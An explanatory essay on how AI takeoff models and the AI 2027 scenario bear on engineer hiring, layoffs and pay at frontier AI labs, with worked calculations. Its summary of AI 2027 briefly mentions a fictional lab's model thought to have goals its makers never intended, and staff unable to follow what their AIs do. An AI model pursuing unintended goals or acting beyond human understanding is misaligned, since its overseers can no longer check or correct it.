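# What AI takeoff models predict for hiring and pay at frontier AI labs, and what happened from 2024 to 2026

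## How a model of AI progress implies a number of jobs and a wage

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from assisting AI research to doing it, which speeds up AI progress. A takeoff model is a quantitative model, or a dated scenario, of how fast this happens and what drives it. Economists and forecasters build these models mainly to estimate how long AI will take to go from doing some share of the research to doing all of it. The people who do the research today appear in the equations as a quantity of labour. Once the equations specify how useful that labour is at each stage, they also have implications for how many people a company would want to employ and how much it would be willing to pay them, even if the modeller never mentions either.

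Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### What the staff do, and what research needs

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). "Lab" is a slightly misleading word for firms of this size. Engineers write the software that trains the models, serves them to customers and turns them into products. Researchers decide what to try next, run experiments and interpret the results. Go-to-market staff sell the products, fit them to customers' systems and provide support. Administrative staff handle finance, legal work and recruiting.

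Engineers and researchers are hard to separate, because researchers also write a lot of code. Kwa (2026), in a note for the AI evaluator METR, assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. That is roughly the median of the values that people Kwa asked considered reasonable.

Research is a small part of what the labs advertise for. In early March 2026, go-to-market roles made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7% (Denain and Hutcheson 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). These are shares of listings rather than staff, and a single listing can lead to ten hires or none. The mix of roles matters for testing takeoff models, which are about engineering and research, because a lab could stop hiring engineers entirely and still increase its headcount quickly by adding salespeople.

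What does the research itself require? The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the more detailed takeoff models, has three main inputs:

- Coding labour is the work of implementing experiments and the software around them.
- Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and at reading their results.
- Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses to test research ideas, as opposed to serving customers.

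In the AI Futures Project's model, coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a lab runs, and research taste determines how much the lab gains from each one. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the training recipe will make models better at mathematics. Someone has to write and debug the code for the test, which may then occupy many chips for days. The researcher needs taste to pick that idea over fifty others, and later to judge whether the improvement is real.

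More of one input doesn't always make up for too little of another. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected AI to help with experiment design and subtle bugs, and to speed up analysis. They saw computing power for large experiments and the time experiments take to run as likely bottlenecks. Small tests only partly avoid these bottlenecks, because some algorithms work at large scale but fail at small scale.

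### Marginal product and the ceiling on pay

The marginal product of a worker is the extra output from employing one more person while everything else stays the same. If a lab produces $300 million of value a year with 100 engineers and would produce $302 million with 101, the marginal product of an engineer is $2 million a year. That is the most the lab would pay the 101st engineer, because at a salary of $2.5 million it would lose $500,000 a year on the hire.

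Actual pay can be well below this ceiling. If only one employer wants a skill, it needs to offer only a little more than the person could earn elsewhere. If five labs want it, they bid against each other and pay moves up towards the marginal product. So a takeoff model that implies a marginal product sets an upper limit on pay, but predicting a salary also requires an assumption about competition between employers.

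Marginal product is also easy to confuse with average output. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's revenue per employee was above $6.6 million for the year to September 2026. But much of that revenue depends on chips and existing models, and would keep coming in if one engineer left. One more engineer could therefore add very little even when revenue per employee is very high. A lab with hardly any revenue might still gain a great deal from one more good researcher.

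A person's marginal product depends on what they have to work with. A researcher with excellent ideas but no chips adds almost nothing. AI does some of people's work more cheaply, which lowers the value of having a human do it, but it also produces more of everything their remaining work depends on, which raises the value of that work.

### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a cost-conscious buyer's use of it relative to the other rises by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

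Kwa's example of substitutes is butter and margarine, since someone with plenty of margarine can do without butter. Left and right shoes are an extreme case of complements, because a thousand extra left shoes are worthless without matching right shoes. Kwa then asks whether coding and the rest of a researcher's job are more like butter and margarine or more like left and right shoes.

The standard formula for this is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). With equal weights on code C and non-code work N, research output is

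Y = [½·C^ρ + ½·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If both inputs start at 1 and code alone grows eightfold, output rises 3.7-fold when σ = 2. It rises 2.8-fold when σ = 1, where the formula simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas form. When σ = 0.5, it rises only 1.8-fold, and no amount of code could more than double it.

In practice, people would also change how they divide their time, which is how the model bears on jobs. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated what division of researchers' time would produce that increase, assuming they divide it in the way that is best for research. When coding and other work are complements, faster coding moves people into whatever is now holding up the research, so if σ is 0.5, coding falls from 50% of their time to 17%. People code more when the two are substitutes,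 and if σ is 2, coding rises to 83% of their time.

The same formula has consequences for pay. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI labour and compute, with compute fixed and ρ = −0.2 (so σ is about 0.83, and the two are mild complements). Those values imply that ten times as much labour makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it 6 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast. The first tenfold increase cuts the marginal product of labour by nearly four fifths and raises that of compute 3.4-fold.

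A human skill that AI cannot yet supply could be in the same position as compute in this example. It is a bottleneck skill if it limits the speed of the whole research process. As AI makes the other inputs abundant, the marginal product of people with the bottleneck skill rises, and so does the most a lab would pay them. People whose work AI now supplies in bulk are in the position of labour, and the most a lab would pay them falls. It isn't clear whether σ is above or below 1 at real labs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ between research compute and labour at four labs and found that they were substitutes under one specification and complements under the other.

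### Why higher productivity can mean more jobs or fewer

If AI lets one engineer do the work of three, the number of engineers a lab needs depends on how much software people want. The lab would need a third as many if that amount never changed, but software also gets cheaper, and people generally buy more of something when its price falls.

Suppose AI triples each engineer's output and pay per engineer is unchanged. The cost of producing software falls to a third, and with enough competition the price does too. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Customers then buy 3^e times as much software. Since each engineer produces three times as much, companies need 3^e / 3, or 3^(e − 1), times as many engineers.

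The same technology can shrink or grow a firm's workforce, depending only on its customers. A firm with 1,000 engineers ends up with about 577 if *e* is 0.5, a fall of 42%, and about 1,732 if *e* is 1.5, a rise of 73%.

This calculation assumes the firm can hire as many engineers as it likes at the going rate. If instead no more engineers are available and none of the existing ones leave, the number of jobs stays fixed and pay changes by a factor of 3^(1 − 1/e) in the same setup.

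| Elasticity of demand | Engineers, if pay is fixed | Pay, if the number of engineers is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | down 42% | down 67% |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | up 73% | up 44% |

Real labour markets fall somewhere between the two columns. For rare skills, the right-hand column is probably the better guide, at least for a few years, because experienced researchers take a long time to train.

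The headcount formula comes from Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, who used it to explain why mechanised industries first gained jobs and later lost them. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. By the second half of the twentieth century, most people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts barely raised sales. Production jobs in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of trade. Bessen wrote in a VoxEU column that the elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls as productivity grows, and that the rate of productivity growth influences how fast it changes.

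Frontier labs differ from cotton mills in at least two ways that matter here. First, pay is a smaller part of their costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes. If engineers account for half the cost of a product and chips for the rest, tripling the engineers' output cuts the total cost by a third. The elasticity of demand must then be about 2.7, rather than 1, to keep the number of engineers from falling. Job losses therefore occur over a wider range of elasticities than in the simple example.

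The other difference is that a lab uses much of its software itself, for research, and this internal software has no market price. "Demand" for it means how much more engineering the lab wants when engineering gets cheaper, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Kwa's model, if AI makes coding *g* times faster, the time spent on coding relative to other work changes by a factor of g^(σ − 1). This is the headcount formula with σ in place of *e*.

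### What the modellers state and what only follows from their models

Most takeoff models do not forecast hiring or pay at the labs. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, calculates paths for software, hardware, spending on training and GDP. *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy and links the automation of tasks to growth in output. The AI Futures Project's model mainly estimates how far AI can automate and accelerate AI research. Its projection for the size of the leading lab's workforce is an input that the forecasters chose.

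Other models hold the workforce constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes a fixed stock of human researchers to examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in people or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without such growth. Neither paper predicts a hiring freeze. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "automatability", meaning that AI can match human researchers at equal cost, from actual automation, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed after that point.

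The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Reaching this milestone may not lead to layoffs, because a lab that can keep both its engineers and its AI might well get the most done that way. We can't tell from the milestone alone whether the engineers' marginal product is still above their pay.

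The following sections label each prediction about hiring or pay as *stated* if it appears in a model or scenario itself, or *derived* if it follows from the assumptions of that model or scenario, usually with an extra assumption about demand or competition. A model or scenario's authors may not endorse the predictions derived from it. If a derived prediction fails, the extra assumption could be wrong and the model of AI progress could still be right.

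The models give us three predictions to test. One group of models implies that labs keep hiring and move people to the work that AI cannot yet do. A second group implies that labs stop hiring engineers early and then start laying them off. A third group implies that pay for the scarcest skills rises steeply, then collapses when AI acquires those skills too.

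## First prediction: labs keep hiring and people move to the work AI cannot do

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in a lab's research. The lab could lay off half of its researchers or move them to the tasks that still need people. If research needs all of its tasks done, the remaining tasks limit the lab's output, and moving the freed staff there doubles the labour on them. This is the main argument for continued hiring, and it follows from models that predict very different speeds of takeoff, including one in which AI goes from a fifth of all tasks to all of them in about three years and one in which most of the acceleration is decades away.

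### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures AI progress by "effective compute", which is the computing power used in the largest training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as many operations counts the same as twice as many chips. Parts of the report have aged. Davidson guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034, which already seemed far too late to the blog Astral Codex Ten when it published a plain-language account of the model. But the report is still useful for its treatment of human labour, which goes roughly as follows:

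1. Research is a large set of tasks, all of them needed. Davidson's best guess for ρ in the CES formula is −0.5, so the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is about 0.67 and they are complements.
2. AI can do a task once effective compute passes a threshold for that task. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 operations and all of them at 10^36, so it takes over tasks in order of difficulty.
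3. Once there is also enough computing power to run the necessary copies of the AI, people leave the automated tasks and spread out over the rest.
4. The number of AI copies keeps growing, so the automated tasks hold back output less and less.

Suppose 1,000 researchers share ten equally important tasks, with 100 people on each. If AI takes over five tasks and the researchers move to the other five, each of those has 200 people. If AI only doubles output on its own five tasks, total output doubles. If AI output on those tasks is practically unlimited, total output rises eightfold. In general, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)^3. Automating 20% of tasks gives a factor of 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75% gives a factor of 4 to 64.

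The upper limit also gives a prediction about jobs, which is derived rather than stated. With unlimited AI output, the automated tasks drop out of the CES formula and total output is

Y = H · [1/(1 − x)]^(1/(1 − σ)),

where H is the number of people, counted so that output before automation equals H. Output is proportional to H, so a lab that dismissed the 500 people whose tasks AI had taken over would get four times its original output instead of eight. The marginal product of a researcher also rises eightfold. At the lower limit, where AI only keeps pace with people, the marginal product stays where it was: one more person adds twice as much to each human task, but there are half as many human tasks to add to. So in this simplified version the ceiling on pay is somewhere between unchanged and eight times higher. The full model gives smaller gains, because experiments also need computing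 power, and neither people nor AI can substitute for it completely.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, this period lasts about 5 years, measured from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. It would last about 12 years if AI did not help with research. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median was 4.3 years, because AI starts on those tasks earlier.

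The model assumes continued hiring rather than predicting it. Davidson assumed that the human labour going into AI software research would grow by about 20% a year before investors recognise AI's economic potential and 25% a year afterwards. At 25%, compounded continuously, the number of people would grow to about 2.9 times its starting level over a 4.3-year takeoff. These rates are for the whole field, so an individual lab could grow faster or slower.

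Davidson's later work is mostly about what happens after AI can do all AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from better AI to better research could then outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson put about 60% on such an explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% on it compressing more than ten. He described this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little trust. The 2023 report already had superintelligence arriving within about a year of full automation, so the later work is more a change of focus than a reversal. But it suggests that the period of moving people between tasks would be short and that much faster progress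 would follow.

### Why the change could take decades

The same arithmetic gives a slower takeoff if tasks are stronger complements. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" because every task is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. They use a σ of 0.3. With that value in the formula above, unlimited automation of half the tasks raises output 2.7-fold instead of eightfold. Dismissing the displaced half of the staff would still halve that output, to 1.35-fold.

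Jones and Tonetti also have historical evidence that people can keep moving to tasks that haven't been automated for a long time. They estimate that the share of tasks performed by machines in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67% to 19%, but labour's share of income only fell from 65% to 58%. The exact task percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because they come from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

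They say that a worker's wage can rise with automation because the worker's tasks complement the automated ones. In their simulations, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income mostly means that the model stops being usable around then.) *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link in research: computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

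Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work, and they expect the last step to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, nearly 40 years after the first central power station.

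Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI, which includes monitoring and auditing it, and specifying what it should do. They expect market forces to drive most of this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They also expect the value of a task to fall once AI does it cheaply, so people will concentrate on the remaining tasks, including ones that don't exist yet.

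Narayanan applied this to AI researchers in a 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, which the newsletter AI as Normal Technology published. It divides software engineering into three layers:

- Deciding what to build, which includes understanding customers and writing the specification.
- Executing, meaning the actual coding and debugging.
- Delivering, which covers testing, maintenance, integration into customers' systems and being accountable for the result.

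Narayanan estimates that execution was perhaps a third of the work before AI, and thinks AI is reducing only that part while the other two are, if anything, growing. If execution took no time and nothing else changed, the same team could finish 1.5 times as many projects. Under Kwa's assumption that researchers spent half their time coding, eliminating coding time would double the number. For AI research, Narayanan expects effort to shift from building systems to evaluating them, because AI is better at tasks whose results it can check automatically.

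A third argument, from the research group Epoch AI, is that labs will earn more by automating ordinary office work than by building narrow research assistants. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US output per worker since 1988. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They expect AI to take over jobs over several years or even decades, with a long period in which it is better than people at some tasks but worse at complementary ones. Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years (*The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, 2025).

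Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale, with research jobs among the last to go. Their evidence for that order is weaker for AI research than for science in general.

Their main example is medical science, where they judge that only 6 of 14 typical tasks can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Many of the others involve handling samples or equipment. AI researchers do nearly all of their work on a computer. Narayanan observed in the keynote that software engineers and AI researchers have faced the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists, the opposite of the order Erdil and Barnett expect.

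### What a lab should look like if this is right

None of these authors forecasts the headcount of a frontier lab, so much of the pattern below is derived.

| Pattern at a lab | Stated or derived | Extra assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff grows | Derived; growth in human research labour is an input in the Open Philanthropy model | Extra research and products stay valuable as output per person rises |
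| More supervision and evaluation | Stated by Narayanan and Kapoor for work in general, and by Narayanan for AI research | Labs hire for this work as well as reassigning existing staff |
| More deployment and sales | Derived from Erdil and Barnett | Customers need people to help them adopt AI |
| Pay rises broadly | Derived; Jones and Tonetti state only that wages can rise with automation | People can change tasks, and labs compete for them |
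| No sudden break | Stated by Narayanan, and by Erdil and Barnett for the whole economy | AI reaches the last research tasks gradually |

The prediction about pay depends heavily on how easily staff can move between tasks. If engineers can become good evaluators within a few months, labs can't pay evaluators much more than engineers for long, because engineers would switch. The gains from automation then reach most of the technical staff. If engineers can't switch, the gains go to the people who already have the bottleneck skill, which is where the third prediction starts.

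Growth in deployment and sales staff is weak evidence for the view, because a lab with a popular product would hire salespeople under almost any theory of takeoff.

### Whether there is work to move to, and who can do it

The historical argument has a gap because past machines mostly replaced muscle and routine work, and people moved to work that needed more thought. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* asks what role is left for human brains once machines take over brain work too. Jones and Tonetti's data can't be used to answer that question, since between 1950 and 2023 there was always a large set of tasks that no machine could do.

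Narayanan answers that judgement and creativity are hard to check automatically, so AI will improve at them more slowly. The keynote presents its explanations as hypotheses that still need testing, and limits the whole framework to the period before a discontinuity such as self-improving AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a related objection to Jones's work. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does. The disagreement is largely about when the weak links will disappear, and both sides can accept that people are valuable until then.

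People must also be able to do the remaining work. In Davidson's model, they switch tasks instantly and do the new task as well as the old one. Davidson listed the lack of a delay as a limitation. He noted that the delay matters most if AI takes over whole jobs, and less if it takes over parts of jobs and people carry on with the rest. Allowing for this delay and for slow deployment of AI, he expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations.

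The formula can be used to estimate roughly how productive a displaced coder must be in a new role to be worth keeping. Suppose AI output is unlimited on half the tasks, pay is unchanged and was initially equal to marginal product, and extra research is as valuable as before. With Davidson's σ, the coder must be at least an eighth as productive as the people already in that role. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the threshold is 37%. But if AI only matches human output on the automated tasks, the coder must be fully as productive as the others. The case for keeping people is therefore weakest early on, when AI has taken over some of their work but does not yet produce much more of it than they did.

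Partial automation makes it easier for people to move to work AI cannot do, because they keep the same job and spend their time differently. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher expected AI to manage sample tasks from their job by around 2028 but did not expect to lose the job by early 2029.

### How long the reallocation lasts

Davidson's own framework poses the most serious problem for this prediction. If the share of research tasks AI can do rises from 20% to 100% in four or five years, people can move to the remaining tasks only temporarily. They also have less time to move as full automation approaches. In the median simulation results, AI software doubles in quality every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. Someone who spends a year learning to do work AI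 can't yet do could finish after AI has learned to do it too.

People who expect slow adoption reply that lab results don't translate directly into job losses. Narayanan argues that even self-improving AI would leave most of the practical barriers in place, including unreliable behaviour, integration with existing systems, regulation and organisations' unwritten knowledge. His team found that accuracy rose dramatically across models released over roughly two years, while their measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI could also be called self-improving just because it proposes changes to its training recipe, tests them and keeps the ones that work. Such an AI has helped to build its successor, but it hasn't replaced the worldwide community of researchers whose ideas go into AI.

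This reply is more convincing for the labs' customers than for the labs' own research. Hospitals and banks have regulators, old software and a low tolerance for errors. A lab testing a new training method on its own chips is much less constrained by these, so Davidson expected only short delays there. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly don't dispute this, since they say their argument about slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

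So slow adoption protects some lab jobs much better than others. If customers take decades to reorganise around AI, labs need people to sell it, fit it to each customer's systems and check that it works, and those jobs could keep growing after AI has taken over most of the research. Engineers and researchers are safe only while research still has weak links they can work on, which in Davidson's framework is a matter of years.

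## Second prediction: engineer hiring stops early and layoffs follow

People can only move to work AI cannot yet do if that work lasts long enough to be worth learning. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, such work lasts a few months. AI becomes better at coding than the best human engineers in March 2027, and better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December. A lab that expected this would have good reasons to stop hiring engineers well before March. But the scenario includes no hiring freeze and no layoffs caused by automation at the lab it describes, so most of the second prediction is inferred from the scenario rather than stated in it.

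### Jobs in the scenario

The lab is OpenBrain, a fictional US company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its models are named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the rapid acceleration had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

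The passages on jobs deal with programmers in the wider economy and with OpenBrain's own staff, and the two groups fare differently.

| Date in the scenario | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Wider economy | The job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil"; people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a lot |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain | Every researcher becomes the manager of an AI team |
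| March 2027 | OpenBrain | AI automates coding; the engineers stay, because managing the AIs takes skills the AIs lack |
| May 2027 | OpenBrain | The company sidelines or fires some staff over security clearances |
| June 2027 | OpenBrain | Most staff can't usefully contribute; removing all of them would slow research by 50% |
| July 2027 | Wider economy | Hiring of new programmers has "nearly stopped"; consultants who help businesses adopt AI do very well |
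| September 2027 | OpenBrain | Staff can barely follow what the AIs are doing |
| October 2027 | Wider economy | AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year |

The scenario's only hiring stop happens outside OpenBrain, in July 2027. It comes four months after OpenBrain automates its own coding, because the company keeps its best models to itself until then. If automation also ended hiring inside OpenBrain, the company would stop hiring programmers by March 2027 at the latest, but the scenario doesn't cover its recruitment.

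The dismissals in May happen because a defence contract requires security clearances, not because of productivity. Those dismissed are some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety. Automation matters only because it makes losing them "only somewhat costly".

The June passage gives the most detail on marginal product. OpenBrain's algorithms are then improving ten times as fast as they would without AI, so slowing research by 50% would lose five times as much progress as the whole company could make before AI. Nearly all of that progress comes from a few people with excellent research taste. Most of the others contribute nothing, and some do harm by micromanaging their AIs. A company in this position would pay a great deal to keep the first group and could dismiss the second without losing any output.

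The scenario doesn't explain why OpenBrain doesn't do that, but one plausible reason is that dismissing staff would save little compared with its computing costs. In early 2026, OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing company with about 3,000 people. If it has about that many staff and each costs $1.2 million a year, they cost $3.6 billion in total, while the scenario puts its computing costs for 2026 at $40 billion. Dismissed staff could also take secrets to a competitor, at a time when OpenBrain is very worried about spies.

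After October 2027 the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes to slow down because of public pressure and fears that the most advanced model has goals the company never intended. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers to work on making its models safe, and hundreds more join by January 2028. In this ending, the lab recruits people even though AI is already better than any human at AI research, because it can't trust the AI to check itself.

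### The Automated Coder and its moving date

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, has since replaced the model behind the scenario. The scenario's milestone was the "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of the best human coder faster and cheaply enough for many copies to run. The newer model's milestone is the "Automated Coder", reached when a lab would rather give up its software engineers than its AI.

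The forecast date has moved a lot in both directions. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

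In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid 2028 and Lifland's to mid 2030. The main reason was faster growth in METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

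In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a lab's engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and would be about 20 at the milestone, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. That part would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April, and if that were the right figure for August, the same calculation would give September 2027.

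The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Such an AI could do all AI research, including the parts that need taste. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of these forecasters, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Since the project's model has AI automating coding before research taste, the new forecast implies that coding would probably be automated by the end of 2027.

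Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, the near-stop in programmer hiring would move from July 2027 to spring 2028. The scenario would therefore lead us to expect continued hiring of programmers at the end of 2026, with or without this delay.

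### Why the milestone is not a forecast of layoffs

The definition of an Automated Coder by preference is much weaker than the December 2025 description of an AI replacing a lab's "entire coding staff", which sounds like a forecast of layoffs. The definition compares a lab with AI and no engineers to a lab with engineers and no AI, but real labs can have both.

Suppose a lab's 100 engineers would produce $200 million of value a year without AI, and its AI would produce $300 million without engineers. This lab has reached the milestone. If the engineers and the AI would produce $600 million together, the engineers add $300 million to what the AI would produce alone, or an average of $3 million each. If each engineer costs $1.2 million a year, dismissing all of them would save $120 million but lose $300 million of value.

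Layoffs could also come before the milestone. If AI alone produces $150 million and the two together produce $250 million, the lab would still rather give up its AI than its engineers. But the engineers now add only $100 million to what the AI does, which is less than the $120 million they cost. The lab would make more money by dismissing all of them than by keeping all of them. (Keeping some of them might be better still.)

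The effect on jobs therefore depends on how much engineers add once the AI is there, which the milestone doesn't measure. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, a reader raised a related problem with the uplift method, which is that a speed-up multiplies human work, so a speed-up of any size produces nothing without humans. In the full model, the milestone instead depends on AI being able to do the full range of coding tasks by itself, and the forecasters use uplift to estimate when that will happen. This answers the reader, but not the question of how much an engineer would still contribute alongside such an AI.

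The Superhuman AI Researcher is defined similarly. Roughly, a lab would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. But according to the project's December 2025 description, it also makes all human researchers obsolete. If that is right, the marginal product of a human researcher is close to zero, and layoffs follow unless the lab has another reason to keep people.

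### Why hiring could stop before AI can do the job

A lab could stop hiring engineers before AI automates their work, because new hires take time to become useful. If the lab expects to need them only briefly, it may never recover what it spends on them while they learn.

Suppose an engineer costs $1.2 million a year, produces nothing for the first six months and then produces $2 million a year. The lab can dismiss the engineer without cost once AI automates the job. If that happens after 12 months, the engineer has produced $1 million and cost $1.2 million, so the lab has lost $200,000. After 24 months, the engineer has produced $3 million and cost $2.4 million, a gain of $600,000. The lab breaks even at 15 months. In general, hiring pays only if automation is further away than

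T = m · v / (v − c),

where m is the number of unproductive months, v is the yearly value of the engineer's output after that, and c is the yearly cost.

The threshold applies only to new hires. An engineer who has already finished the six months produces $2 million a year and costs $1.2 million, so is worth keeping until AI takes over the job. The second prediction is therefore that hiring stops first, perhaps more than a year before layoffs. Headcount would fall in between as people leave. If 10% of engineers leave each year, a 15-month freeze would shrink the engineering staff by about 12%.

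A race between labs shortens the hiring freeze. A lead of a few months may be valuable enough to make each engineer's output worth $4 million a year instead of $2 million. Hiring then stops only when automation is less than 8.6 months away, so a lab that expects automation in a year should still be hiring.

If Kokotajlo's April median of mid 2028 is also when engineers stop being worth their pay, the 15-month threshold implies a hiring freeze from about spring 2027. If engineers reach that point at the end of 2027, as the November forecast suggests they might, the freeze should have started by about September 2026, or would start in spring 2027 under the higher value of output.

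OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument at a town hall for developers in late January 2026. He said OpenAI planned to slow its growth dramatically, because it expected to do much more with fewer people, but that it would keep hiring. He wanted to avoid hiring aggressively and then having to tell people that AI had made them unnecessary. (OpenAI later planned to expand its staff.)

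At the World Economic Forum in Davos, also in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could foresee the company needing fewer people, first at junior and then at intermediate levels, but he gave no date. He also thought AI might be 6 to 12 months away from doing most or all of what software engineers do. A lab that was certain of that timeline and had the costs in the first example would have stopped hiring engineers immediately.

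Both companies sell AI for coding, so their leaders have a commercial reason to say that it replaces a lot of labour. But these are the clearest statements of the prediction by people who decide how many engineers a frontier lab hires. Altman plans slower growth rather than a hiring freeze.

### Severance, uncertainty and engineers who stay useful

The example assumes that dismissing someone costs the lab nothing. If the lab must pay six months' severance, each hire costs another $600,000, which changes the threshold a lot.

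| Assumptions | Hiring pays if automation is further away than |
|---|---|
| Output worth $2 million a year, no severance | 15 months |
| Output worth $4 million a year, no severance | 8.6 months |
| Output worth $2 million a year, six months' severance | 24 months |
| Output worth $4 million a year, six months' severance | 11.1 months |
| Output worth $2 million a year, no severance, three unproductive months | 7.5 months |

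Severance therefore strengthens the argument for an early hiring freeze and weakens the argument for layoffs. If an existing engineer's output has fallen to $900,000 a year, the lab loses $300,000 a year by keeping them, so it would take two years to recover $600,000 in severance. Many engineers would leave on their own in that time, so a lab might prefer to wait.

The last row matters because AI may also help new engineers learn a lab's code and tools. If this halves the unproductive period, it halves the threshold too.

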